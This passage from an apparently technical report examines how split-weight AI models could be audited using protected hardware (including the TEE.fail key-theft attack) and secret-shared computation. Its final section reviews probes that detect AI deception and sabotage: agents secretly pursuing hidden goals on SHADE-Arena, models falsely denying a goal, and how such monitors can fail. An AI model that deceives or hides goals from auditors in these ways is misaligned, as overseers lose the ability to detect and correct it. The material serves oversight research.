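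Running tests inside protected hardware may be practical sooner than the limits on frontier models suggest, because a model doesn't need to be very large to justify splitting its training among many people. The 16-bit weights of Pluralis-8B, for example, take up about 16 gigabytes and would easily fit on one H100.

While the TEE is running, however, the full set of weights exists in one place. The chip can't multiply by a weight that is encrypted in the ordinary way, so it has to decrypt each one before using it. The approved program can therefore read all the weights, although no participant can read them from outside. A single flaw in the program or the chip could be enough for a thief to steal them all, whereas before the audit the thief needed a shard from every stage.

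Linking several TEEs doesn't necessarily protect the model from a single flaw. In a server with several protected graphics processors, each may hold only part of the model, but one protected system controls them all, and a flaw in that system could expose every part.

Each holder could instead run a separate TEE that never releases its shard and sends only encrypted activations to the next one. Breaking into one machine would then reveal only that machine's shard. A software or hardware flaw shared by all the machines could still expose the whole model. The tester would also lose much of the convenience of an assembled model, because she would again have to run her experiments across many computers.

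The holders also have to decide whose agreement an audit needs. Even with a TEE, a group with one willing holder from each stage can run an audit against everyone else's wishes. Combining the shards in a TEE is much safer than doing so on an ordinary computer, but the holders who refused would still bear the loss if the weights leaked. An attacker could propose an audit to get the shards together, so every participating holder should check the software or have someone she trusts check it.

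A network might go further and keep its only copy of the model permanently in a TEE. It would then have to save the encrypted weights to disk, with a key available only to approved software, or lose the model whenever the machine stopped. It would also need to decide who can approve new versions of that software. Changing three boot-menu entries was enough to stop Li and colleagues' system from releasing a key. If a similar update locked the only copy of a model, there would be no other copy to load.

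## What protected hardware costs and what its guarantee rests on

Running a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) barely slows its arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, multiplied large matrices on Nvidia's B300, a recent graphics processor (GPU), at 99.8% of the normal speed. The delays come from protecting whatever passes between chips, which happens in three places:

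- The main processor and the GPU exchange data, such as prompts and finished tokens. On the B300, protection cut the speed of copying from the GPU to the main processor from 57 to 12 gigabytes per second.
- The main processor sends the GPU a command for each operation. On the B200, a close relative of the B300, each command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5.
- If a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs exchange data. Between B200s, encryption cut the speed of this traffic by 10–18%, and small messages took about four times as long.

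The B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai. Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies sell confidential computing, so they benefit if the performance loss looks small, although both papers report some large losses.

The extra time per command can explain the delay in a real model. Software running Qwen3.5-9B on a B200, with eight requests at once, sent about 185 commands per step to produce the next token. An extra 12 microseconds per command adds about 2.3 milliseconds, which matches the rise from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds per step that Asad and Grunseid measured. A larger batch makes each step longer without adding commands, so the percentage slowdown falls.

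### Why the measurements disagree

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a slowdown of only 4–8% on an H100 rented from Microsoft Azure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured a larger slowdown in July 2026 on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100, the same kind of machine that ran AVERI's test of Gemini. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest slowdown, on an H200.

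| Measured by | GPUs and model | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama2 7B | 4–8% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15% less throughput, 22% longer wait for the first token |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% less throughput, 28% longer wait for the first token |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama-3.1-8B | 35–74% more time between tokens |
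| Yin and Wang | One B300, several models | 13–28% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Usually about 1% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 1.5% or 3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training two models | 10–13% cost |

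Wang and colleagues published throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as percentages of the protected machine's speed. The table expresses them as percentages of the unprotected speed, to match the other rows.

Much of the spread in speed loss comes from software. An ordinary server copies one token out of the GPU while the GPU works on the next, but protection forces the GPU to wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid removed most of the loss by moving the copying to a separate thread. On the B300, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed for one model by changing one setting. A tester who rents a protected machine with standard software should therefore expect a loss closer to 30% than 1%.

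The slowdown also depends on the length of the answers. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, protection reduced speed by 14% when answers were 256 tokens long and by 1% when they were 2,048. Many benchmarks ask for very short answers, so their slowdown may be closer to the higher figure. Even a 14% loss of speed would add only about an hour and forty minutes to a ten-hour test.

An audit also has to load the model each time it starts a new TEE. Loading GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took Yin and Wang 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one they had adapted. Both times are short compared with most audits.

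All these tests used a complete model on one server. The results should carry over to a split model if the holders assemble it in a single TEE. If each holder runs a separate TEE, data also has to travel between machines. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 gigabytes per second between rented protected machines, compared with 40 without protection. That limit would badly slow a model whose GPUs exchange data at every layer, but it would hardly affect a pipeline spread across home internet connections, which are already much slower.

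The expensive case is a TEE with no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues paid these prices in their prototype:

| Where the model ran | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon enclave, main processor only | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary machine, main processor only | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary machine with a GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Protection roughly doubled the price of using the ordinary processor, mainly because the enclave needed a machine twice as large. Generating 3,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost $87 and take more than nine days in the enclave, compared with $1.80 and about two hours on the GPU.

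Despite these prices, some TEEs without a GPU may still be reasonable choices. Chrapek and colleagues found that protection reduced throughput by less than 10% on newer Intel processors with built-in matrix hardware. For small batches and short prompts, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as those processors. A tester who asks one question at a time and reads each answer might not need a GPU.

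### Reading activations may cost more

Nobody appears to have measured how much overhead a TEE adds to interpretability work, so any estimate must come from how protected GPUs handle commands and how interpretability tools send them.

Fast serving software records the commands for a step once, then replays them together as a CUDA graph. Asad and Grunseid tested how this changes the slowdown from protection, using a simplified 36-layer model that needed 181 commands per step. When the main processor sent the commands one by one, protection lengthened a step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.41. When it sent the whole step as one graph, protection lengthened the step from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, a factor of 1.04. Sending commands one by one added about 20 microseconds per command under protection, more than the 12 microseconds they measured for a single command, so their simple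 formula doesn't account for all of the added time.

Many interpretability tools have to send commands one by one, because they stop the model partway through to read or change an activation. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) measured the resulting slowdown without a TEE. Changing the activations of one layer in Llama-3.1-8B increased the time between tokens by 154% with NNsight, the library that NDIF uses, and by 443% with TransformerLens, another common library.

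In a TEE, giving up the graph and encrypting every command would probably both slow these tools. Asad and Grunseid's test of Qwen3.5-9B gives a rough idea of the combined slowdown. With graphs and no protection, the model produced 1,772 tokens per second. Sending commands separately reduced this to 246, and adding protection reduced it to 127. Most of the loss came from giving up the graph, which would slow a tester's work on an unprotected server as well.

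Yin and Wang explain the delays differently. On their B300, sending commands separately slowed protected and unprotected runs equally, and they traced the extra delay in protected runs to small copies of data. If they are right, a tester can send commands separately without much extra delay from the protection, but moving activations off the GPU in small copies would slow her down.

Suppose an auditor wants the residual stream after each of 32 layers for a million tokens. At 4,096 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, that is 262 gigabytes. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured, copying it in large blocks would take 22 seconds with protection and 5 without. Copying each layer's stream separately for each token would take 32 million copies. Yin and Wang measured 40 microseconds for a very small copy with protection and 17 without, so the job would take at least 21 minutes with protection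 and 9 without. She would do better to collect the activations on the GPU and move them in bulk, or to analyse them there and move only the results.

Newer tools make this easier by building the measurement into the graph. With OrigaMI, changing one layer added 1.2% to the time between tokens, and a probe's score takes up a few bytes. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool from IBM that records activations within the graph by default. Blum and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders added more overhead, 3–9% on one layer and 14–43% on five. Much of that is extra arithmetic on the GPU, which a TEE should barely slow.

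These tools work best when the tester already knows what she wants to measure. To add a new measurement, she would normally have to restart the serving software, which took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model. That delay is acceptable for exploratory work unless the other parties have to approve each new measurement.

Nvidia also disables GPU profiling in protected mode because detailed timings could leak secrets. Approved software can still read activations, but its developer will have more trouble finding out why the software is slow.

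The training figures are the closest available guide to the overhead of fine-tuning tests. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10–13% to encrypted traffic between GPUs, so the overhead should be lower for fine-tuning a model that fits on one GPU.

### A physical attack for less than $1,000

The guarantee depends on secret keys inside the chips. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (October 2025) that someone with physical access to a server can steal these keys. Their attack uses a device that sits between the main processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts.

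They took an attestation key from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for software running outside any TEE, and the reports passed as genuine. They could also present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, so a customer would believe an unprotected GPU was protected. They also extracted signing keys from protected software on AMD's newest server processors. One of the systems they broke was dstack, the software Yin and Wang later used to run their protected machines.

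The weakness comes from how current server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always looks the same after encryption, so an observer can look for patterns. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix this with a software update to its processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a fix requires a hardware change.

Intel says in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice that physical attacks of this type are outside what it promises to prevent. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research. Both companies had responded the same way to two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

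Some later attacks don't need physical access, so locked doors and cameras would not stop them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret behind their attestation keys. A tester can refuse reports from that generation of chips, but she can't exclude hardware because of an attack she doesn't know about.

During an audit, an operator with a stolen key could read both sides' secrets or sign a false result. If a tester accepts any Intel server with a valid report, her protection depends on the least-guarded chip she would accept. A thief can open one server at home, take its key, and forge reports for many others until someone discovers the theft and revokes the key.

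### Who can touch the machine

Shard holders who run their own computers have physical access to them, which gives each holder a chance to attack her own TEE. In an ordinary pipeline, the attack would give her no new weights, because she can already read those of her own stage. It could reveal activations to her and, if she has the first stage, the tester's prompts. It could also let her return false activations with a report that appears to prove they are correct.

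The attack is more serious if the network relies on TEEs to hide the weights from the holders. With one stolen key, a holder could pretend to own many protected machines and request a different stage for each. She could then collect all the stages at once instead of leaving and rejoining over time, so transforms would offer little protection.

The risk is greater when every machine holds the same secret. Secret, a blockchain network, keeps one master key inside the TEE of every participant who validates transactions. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking a single machine. Suppose 80 machines, about as many as ran the middle stages of Pluralis-8B, each held a key to a complete model. If each owner independently had a 1% chance of attacking successfully, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 55%.

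A guarded data centre is much safer than 80 homes, because few people can reach the machines and someone may notice tampering. But the company that runs the data centre, which in the Gemini trial was Google itself, can also reach the machines. TEE.fail showed that such a company may not need the chip maker's help to defeat a TEE.

The holders of a split model can assemble it for an audit in a data centre whose operator has no stake in the model or the result. They still need evidence that the machine is there, because an attestation report normally identifies the chip and software but not the building. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are starting to check a machine's location or to accept only listed processors in places known to be secure. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they run.

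All these remedies require somebody to decide which machines are acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with a network that anyone may join. But the network could require approval only for the two or three machines used for audits, so thousands of strangers could still train the model on their own computers.

Running larger models requires extra trust in the operator. On a B300 server, the operator's software decides which GPUs can communicate, and Yin and Wang found that attestation doesn't cover that software or its settings. The GPU's memory is another possible weak point. Chrapek and colleagues noted that the H100 doesn't encrypt this memory and expected the next generation to do so. But Yin and Wang describe the memory of newer GPUs as blocked from outside access and still unencrypted.

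Even in a well-guarded data centre, the parties have to trust the chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from different makers, so that each party can choose which report to believe. This makes it easier for a tester to detect a false result, but it also gives a thief more places to steal the weights. For example, if each of two makers independently has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both reports are unreliable is only 0.25%, but the chance that at least one machine exposes the weights is 9.75%, nearly double the risk with one maker.

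## Running tests on secret-shared weights

The parties can avoid relying on a chip maker by keeping the weights in secret shares and running the model with secure multi-party computation (MPC).

The holders of a model split by layers could convert it to secret shares without assembling it. One participant from each pipeline stage would split her weights into shares and send one share of each weight to every computing machine. As with a TEE, the holders of an unextractable model would all have to do this between the same two rounds of transforms. Unlike with a TEE, the full weights would never come together in usable form.

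### Multiplying two numbers that nobody knows

Suppose Ada and Ben hold a model in shares. Their arithmetic works like a three-digit counter that returns to 0 after 999, so 1,004 becomes 4 and −13 becomes 987. A weight of 4 can be stored as 731 on Ada's machine and 273 on Ben's. Ada learns nothing about the weight from 731, because Ben's share could be any number from 0 to 999. Real systems use larger counters, often with 2^64 values.

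The model has to combine this weight with an activation of 3, which Ada and Ben hold as shares of 608 and 395. They can add the two values without exchanging messages. Ada adds her two shares and gets 339, Ben adds his and gets 668, and the total of 1007 wraps around to 7 on the counter.

Multiplying is harder because (731 + 273) × (608 + 395) includes the term 731 × 395, and neither Ada nor Ben has both of those numbers. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers and their product, prepared in advance. Ada and Ben hold the triple in shares too, so neither knows its values.

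| Number | True value | Ada's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 731 | 273 |
| Activation | 3 | 608 | 395 |
| Triple: first number | 17 | 460 | 557 |
| Triple: second number | 52 | 905 | 147 |
| Triple: their product | 884 | 312 | 572 |

1. Ada subtracts her share of 17 from her share of the weight, and her share of 52 from her share of the activation. She sends Ben the results, 271 and 703.
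2. Ben does the same and sends Ada 716 and 248.
3. Both add up what they have. 271 + 716 is 987, or −13, and 703 + 248 is 951, or −49. They now know that the weight is 13 less than the first random number and the activation is 49 less than the second.
4. Each takes her or his share of 884, subtracts 13 times the share of 52, and subtracts 49 times the share of 17. Ada also adds 13 × 49 = 637. She ends up with 644 and Ben with 368.
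5. 644 + 368 is 1,012, or 12 on the counter, which is 4 × 3.

Ada and Ben learn nothing from −13 and −49 as long as the random numbers stay secret. If they reused the triple for another weight, 6, they would see −11 and know that the second weight was 2 larger than the first. Each new secret therefore needs a new random number to mask it.

### Why some steps cost more than others

Matrix products take a lot of arithmetic but few messages. Multiplying a residual stream of 4,096 numbers by a square matrix takes 16.8 million multiplications. If Ada and Ben mask the matrix as a whole, they exchange the masked weights only once, because the weights don't change. After that, each sends 4,096 masked activations per token.

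Three holders can multiply secret-shared numbers without triples. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) splits each number into three shares and gives each holder two of them, so any two shares that have to be multiplied are already together on some machine. Each holder adds up her products and sends one masked total per result, which comes to about 33 kilobytes per holder per token for the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

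Comparisons are much harder. The toy model replaces negative results with zero, but Ada can't tell from her share, 608, whether the shared number is negative. The sign depends on what her share and Ben's add up to, so they have to work it out together without revealing either share. Dong and colleagues use three comparisons for each number that goes through GeLU, a common activation function, to determine which of four simple formulas applies. The holders compute all four formulas and use the secret results of the comparisons to select one, so nobody learns which was selected.

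Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, requires finding the largest score, computing an exponential for each score and dividing. Dong and colleagues replace the exponential of *x* with (1 + *x*/32)^32, which takes five squarings. For *x* = −1 this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368.

Rescaling is necessary because shares are whole numbers. To keep two decimal places, 1.50 and 2.00 are stored as 150 and 200, and their product, 30,000, has to be divided by 100. On a six-digit counter, the shares of 30,000 might be 812,345 and 217,655. Dividing each by 100 and dropping the remainder gives 8,123 and 2,176, which add up to 10,299 instead of 300, because the original sum wrapped round at 1,000,000 and the new sum is too small to wrap. The holders have to correct for this jointly after almost every product.

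In PUMA, a transformer layer begins and ends with shares of the residual stream:

1. The holders normalise the stream, which takes a joint calculation of one over a square root.
2. They multiply it by three secret matrices to get the queries, keys and values that attention uses, and rescale the results.
3. They multiply queries by keys and apply softmax.
4. They multiply the proportions by the values and then by another secret matrix, and add the result to the stream. The addition needs no messages.
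5. They normalise again, multiply by a large matrix, apply the activation function, multiply by another matrix and add the result to the stream.

The non-linear steps take a smaller share of the running time as models grow. A likely reason is that widening a model adds matrix arithmetic faster than it adds activations. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that activation functions, softmax and normalisation took 49% of the time for BERT-base (110 million parameters), 36% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 23% for Llama2-7B. These percentages exclude rescaling.

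The choice of cryptography also affects the running time and the amount of data sent. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used encryption for the matrix products, which reduced the data sent but took more computation. Multiplying by the weight matrices took 316 of the 478 seconds that LLaMA-7B needed. The activation function took only 17 seconds but accounted for about a third of the data sent.

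These approximations barely change a model's scores. Llama2-7B scored 69.9% on a word-prediction test under Sigma and 70.2% without it. A safety audit that looks for rare failures would need its own comparison of results with and without the approximations.

### Who has to be honest

A semi-honest participant follows the protocol but tries to learn what she can from the messages she receives. A malicious one may also send false numbers. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and found that 55 assume semi-honest participants and only four protect against malicious ones.

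This is a serious gap for an audit. If Ben adds 5 to his final share, the product becomes 17, and Ada cannot tell. A holder could lower a deception probe's score in the same way. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a three-party system, Mosformer, that protects against this kind of cheating. On BERT and GPT-2, they report speeds comparable to or better than those of several semi-honest systems, once preparation is done. Both models are far smaller than those an auditor is likely to worry about.

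Protection against cheating doesn't prevent collusion. In PUMA, any two of the three holders can rebuild the whole model. Sigma has two holders and a dealer who prepares the random numbers, and the dealer could recover everything with the help of either holder.

Involving more holders makes collusion harder. Suppose a tenth of a large network is hostile and the holders are picked from it at random. If any two of three holders could rebuild the model, the chance that at least two are hostile is 2.8%. If rebuilding it takes six of eleven holders, the chance that at least six are hostile is 0.03%.

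More holders also make the computation slower. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four raised the time for one tiny neural network from 72 to 158 milliseconds, not counting network delay. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes tests with up to 63 parties, so large groups are at least possible.

### What a forward pass costs

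Sigma is much faster than PUMA, partly because it uses graphics processors and partly because it uses a different technique for comparisons, called function secret sharing. The holders reveal each activation with a random mask added. The dealer, who knows the mask but not the activation, has already given each holder a key. Each holder applies its key to the masked number and gets a share of the comparison's result, without a long exchange of messages. The drawback is that every activation needs fresh keys, and the keys for a whole model are enormous.

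*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improved on Sigma by turning each non-linear function into at most two such lookups. One returns all the comparisons and the other returns the coefficients of the right formula. This made BERT and GPT models run 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as under Sigma. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ran only 1.05 to 1.22 times as fast, possibly because the non-linear steps matter less in larger models.

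| System | Parties | Model and work | Hardware and network | Time | Data sent or keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens in, 1 out | 128-thread servers, 20 Gbps | 200 s | 1.8 GB sent |
| BumbleBee | Two | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens in, 1 out | 64-thread servers, 1 Gbps | 478 s | 6.3 GB sent |
| Sigma | Two and a dealer | Llama2-7B, 128 tokens in | One A6000 GPU each, 9.4 Gbps | 23 s | 12 GB sent, 255 GB of keys |
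| Sigma | Two and a dealer | Llama2-13B, 128 tokens in | One A6000 GPU each, 9.4 Gbps | 38 s | 19 GB sent, 419 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS | Two and a dealer | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens in | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU each | 8.9 s | 134 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS | Two and a dealer | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens in | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU each | 10.6 s | 160 GB of keys |

PUMA reports around five minutes per token, but its measured times were shorter. The first token took 122 seconds with a 4-token prompt and 200 seconds with an 8-token prompt, and a second token took another 164 seconds.

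The times for Sigma and FuseFSS leave out preparation. FuseFSS took about 5 seconds to generate keys for LLaMA-7B, but the dealer also has to deliver them. Moving Sigma's 255 gigabytes of keys over its test network would take more than three and a half minutes, over nine times as long as the run.

SHAFT (Kei and Chow, 2025) uses a softmax that needs only a fixed number of message rounds. Ma and colleagues tried to run it on GPT-2, but its GPU code didn't work on their hardware, so they could not compare the two.

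The table does not rank the systems, because Das and colleagues found only one pair with directly comparable results among the 1,891 possible pairs of their 62 systems. They also found that the largest model run with full cryptographic protection had stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. One system reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the model. They project from published trends that a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 115 seconds per pass and 1.4 terabytes of keys with Sigma, and about 27 minutes per token with PUMA. Without protection, a token takes tens of milliseconds.

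All the measurements in the table come from fast local connections. At 100 megabits per second, a speed many home connections reach, Sigma's 12 gigabytes of messages for Llama2-7B would take 16 minutes to send, and its keys would take almost six hours.

Network latency adds further delay. Ma and colleagues project that BERT-base, which takes 1.1 seconds on their machines, would take 9.9 seconds over a network that carries 400 megabytes per second with a 4-millisecond round trip. Their formula implies that the holders exchange messages about 1,100 times. At 100 megabits per second with a 40-millisecond round trip, the same small model would take about three minutes.

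The holders therefore need fast links between their machines, which probably means keeping the machines close together. This can undermine the reason for having several holders. PUMA's three test servers all belonged to Alibaba Cloud, so one company had physical control of every share. It would be better, though still expensive, for three companies to keep their own machines in neighbouring buildings.

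### Which results keep the weights secret

Some systems advertised as secure inference protect only the user's prompt. If the weights are public, Ada and Ben can each multiply their share of an activation by a weight of 4 without exchanging messages. A fast running time reported for public weights may therefore leave out much of the work that secret weights require.

Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 49 protect both the prompt and the weights, including PUMA and Sigma. BumbleBee also hides the weights from the user, but one party holds the whole model, so its timings apply to a company with a private model, not to a model split between parties.

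FuseFSS is less clear about whether its LLaMA runs hid the weights. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, and their improvements apply only to the non-linear steps, which require the same work either way. The key sizes suggest that the LLaMA runs did hide the weights. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the keys take up a fixed 57 gigabytes plus 1.6 gigabytes per token. For LLaMA-7B, the fixed part is about 47 gigabytes. Both fixed parts come to roughly 7 bytes per weight, and public weights should need no such material. This is an inference from file sizes, so a tester who plans to rely on FuseFSS's speed should first measure it with secret weights.

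### What an audit adds

Nobody appears to have timed interpretability work on a large secret-shared model, so the estimates below come from the arithmetic and published timings.

A linear probe adds almost no overhead. It multiplies each number in the residual stream by a coefficient and adds up the results. If the coefficients are public, each holder can do this with their own shares. Suppose the stream is (7, 2) and the probe's coefficients are (2, −1), so the score should be 12. Ada's shares of the stream are 640 and 155, and Ben's are 367 and 847, with all arithmetic done modulo 1000. Ada computes 2 × 640 − 155 and gets 125. Ben computes 2 × 367 − 847 and gets 887. They reveal only these two results, which add up to 12, so nobody sees the stream.

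In a real model with 4,096 numbers in the stream, each holder still sends only one number per score. For a million scores, each holder would send 8 megabytes. The holders also don't need to rescale the score together, because anyone can divide it once it is public.

A tester who wants to keep her probe secret can split its coefficients into shares. The holders must then compute one product of secret numbers for each score, which is still far less work than running a single layer of the model.

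Many ways of changing activations are also cheap:

- To add a public steering vector, which pushes the model towards some behaviour, Ada adds it to her share and Ben does nothing. For example, adding (−6, 0) turns (7, 2) into (1, 2), which cancels what layer 1 of the toy model wrote. In PUMA, two holders keep a copy of each share, so both copies have to change.
- To replace an activation with a fixed value, Ada stores that value and Ben stores zero.
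- To copy an activation from one run into another, each holder copies her own share.

None of these needs a message, but the holders have to run the rest of the model again to see the effect.

A sparse autoencoder takes more computation because it sets negative features to zero, which requires a comparison for each feature. An autoencoder with 65,536 features that reads one layer of Llama2-7B would need 8.4 million comparisons for a 128-token prompt. The model itself applies its activation function 45 million times for the same prompt, which took Sigma 2.4 seconds. At the same rate, the autoencoder's comparisons would add about 0.45 seconds to a 23-second run, plus the time for its matrix product, rescaling and extra keys. If the tester wants only 20 features, the holders can skip the rest.

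Reading activations therefore suits MPC much better than generating text, because a probe can score a whole prompt after one forward pass, while a written answer needs another pass for every token. At PUMA's 164 seconds per extra token, 3,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take nearly eight years if the holders generated them one at a time. Gradients and fine-tuning would also need a backward pass on secret-shared values, which the timings above don't include.

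Secret sharing also lets the holders control what an audit reveals, which a pipeline does not. If the shares are the only copy of the weights, Ada can't run even one prompt without Ben, and she can refuse to reveal any result beyond the agreed limit. The holders still have to count the results they reveal, because a tester who gets 4,096 independent probe scores for the same token can solve for the entire stream.

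The holders of the weights would have to set up this arrangement, ideally before anyone needs an audit, because the tester can't do it alone. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers on their own couldn't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider.

### Homomorphic encryption and hybrid systems

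Homomorphic encryption lets one machine compute on encrypted numbers without being able to read them. It avoids the many rounds of messages, so slow connections matter less, but it requires a great deal of computation. Das and colleagues cite a system, NEXUS, that takes 52 seconds per token on four A100 GPUs when it processes 32 queries together. They estimate that a single query would take about 28 minutes per token.

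In the simplest form of encrypted inference, the tester encrypts her prompt and the server applies weights that it can read. This keeps her prompt private, but the server must have the model. If no single party holds the model, the weights would have to be encrypted too, and several people would each have to hold part of the decryption key. Multiplying two encrypted numbers also takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one.

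Some systems save computation by shuffling the numbers instead of encrypting them, which can be risky. Das and colleagues cite an attack that recovered a model's weights from such a system.

Two hybrid designs, SLIP and SecureInfer, keep part of the work in trusted hardware. SLIP splits weight matrices into a small part that carries the most valuable information, which stays on a secure machine, and a larger remainder, which an ordinary machine handles. SecureInfer runs the non-linear steps and other sensitive parts inside a TEE and sends disguised matrix products to an ordinary GPU.

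Hybrids like SecureInfer avoid the most awkward cryptography because a TEE can compare two numbers directly. A tester could also run her probes in the TEE, wherever the software has the residual stream in readable form. But she and the holders would again depend on the chip maker. Both designs also require an owner who starts with the complete model and divides it.

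## Reading internal activity that is split and disguised

Secret sharing and protected hardware hide the weights even from the people who store them. A plain pipeline network avoids that overhead, and a tester can read its activations while it runs. But each participant sees only a few layers, and in an unextractable model the coordinates of the residual stream keep changing. Nobody appears to have published an interpretability study of an unextractable model, or of a large model held in secret shares. The published equations show what the transforms should do to each interpretability tool, but no experiment has tested this.

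### What each method needs from the stages

To train a linear probe, the tester collects activations from prompts with and without some property, such as lying. She then finds a coefficient for each number in the stream so that the weighted sum is high for lies and low for honest answers. A single stage can supply the activations, and once the probe works, its holder only has to send one score per token.

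Stronger probes involve more stages. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes to be false. The probes read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. In a 32-layer model cut into eight equal stages, those layers are each in a different stage. Their simplest probe averages a separate score from each layer, so each holder would send one number. Their most powerful probe, a small transformer that compares layers and tokens, needs the activations from all six stages in one place.

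One way to catch sabotage is to add a question after each of an agent's steps, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for, then fill in "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer and compare a probe's scores for the two. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent secretly pursues a second goal, the best probe ranked a sabotaging step above an innocent one 98.7% of the time. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions did so 97.7% of the time.

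That is a small gain, although the probes take far less compute to run. A more striking result came from two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully. No one could have told them apart by reading the denials, but a probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. The SHADE-Arena agents had instructions to pursue the second goal, and most of the training examples were artificial, so spontaneous deception may be harder to detect.

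A probe can rank examples well and still be a poor detector when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes one that ranked falsified runs above others 97.9% of the time. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsified runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from a different model, Gemini. A tester could likewise run a split model's transcripts through another model, without any help from the holders. She would probably catch lies that contradict something in the transcript, but not a false denial of a goal encoded only in the original model.

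Probes can also learn the wrong property. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) devised three tests, and eight earlier probes each failed at least one. In one test, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appeared in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, appeared in square brackets as instructed. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will mark 11 as the honest answer. The researchers trained a new linear probe on examples that separated truth from obedience, and it passed all three tests, which suggests that better training data can fix much of the problem.

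Activation patching tests whether a part of the model causes an answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which should produce "Mary". A second prompt changes the names so the model gives a different answer. The tester saves the activations from the first run, copies one into the second run, and checks whether the model now answers "Mary". The stage that contains the activation has to save and replace it, and every later stage has to run again. Testing each layer at each token of a 15-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes 480 runs.

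A sparse autoencoder breaks the stream into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It multiplies the stream by an encoder matrix, sets negative results to zero, and uses a decoder matrix to rebuild the stream. A researcher then tries to name each feature from the texts that activate it. Access to one stage is enough to train an autoencoder, but training can take a lot of data. A hundred million tokens, with 4,096 two-byte numbers each, come to 819 gigabytes, which would take 18 hours to send at 100 megabits per second, so it makes more sense for the stage's holder to train the autoencoder on her own machine. Evidence that autoencoders help with audits is mixed. They could reveal the planted objective in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, but Sheshadri and colleagues' agent got little help from white-box tools.

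Gradient attribution estimates the effect of many patches at once. The model runs forward, the later stages run backward from the output to the activation, and the tester multiplies each gradient by the change she wants to make.

The estimate can be badly wrong. In the toy model, "yes" beats "no" 7 to 6 when the stream between the layers is (7, 2). Raising the first number by 1 raises the score for "no" by 3 more than the score for "yes", so the gradient predicts that lowering the first number by 6 will put "no" 18 points further behind. In fact, "no" wins 2 to 1, because layer 2 switches off when the first number falls below 6.

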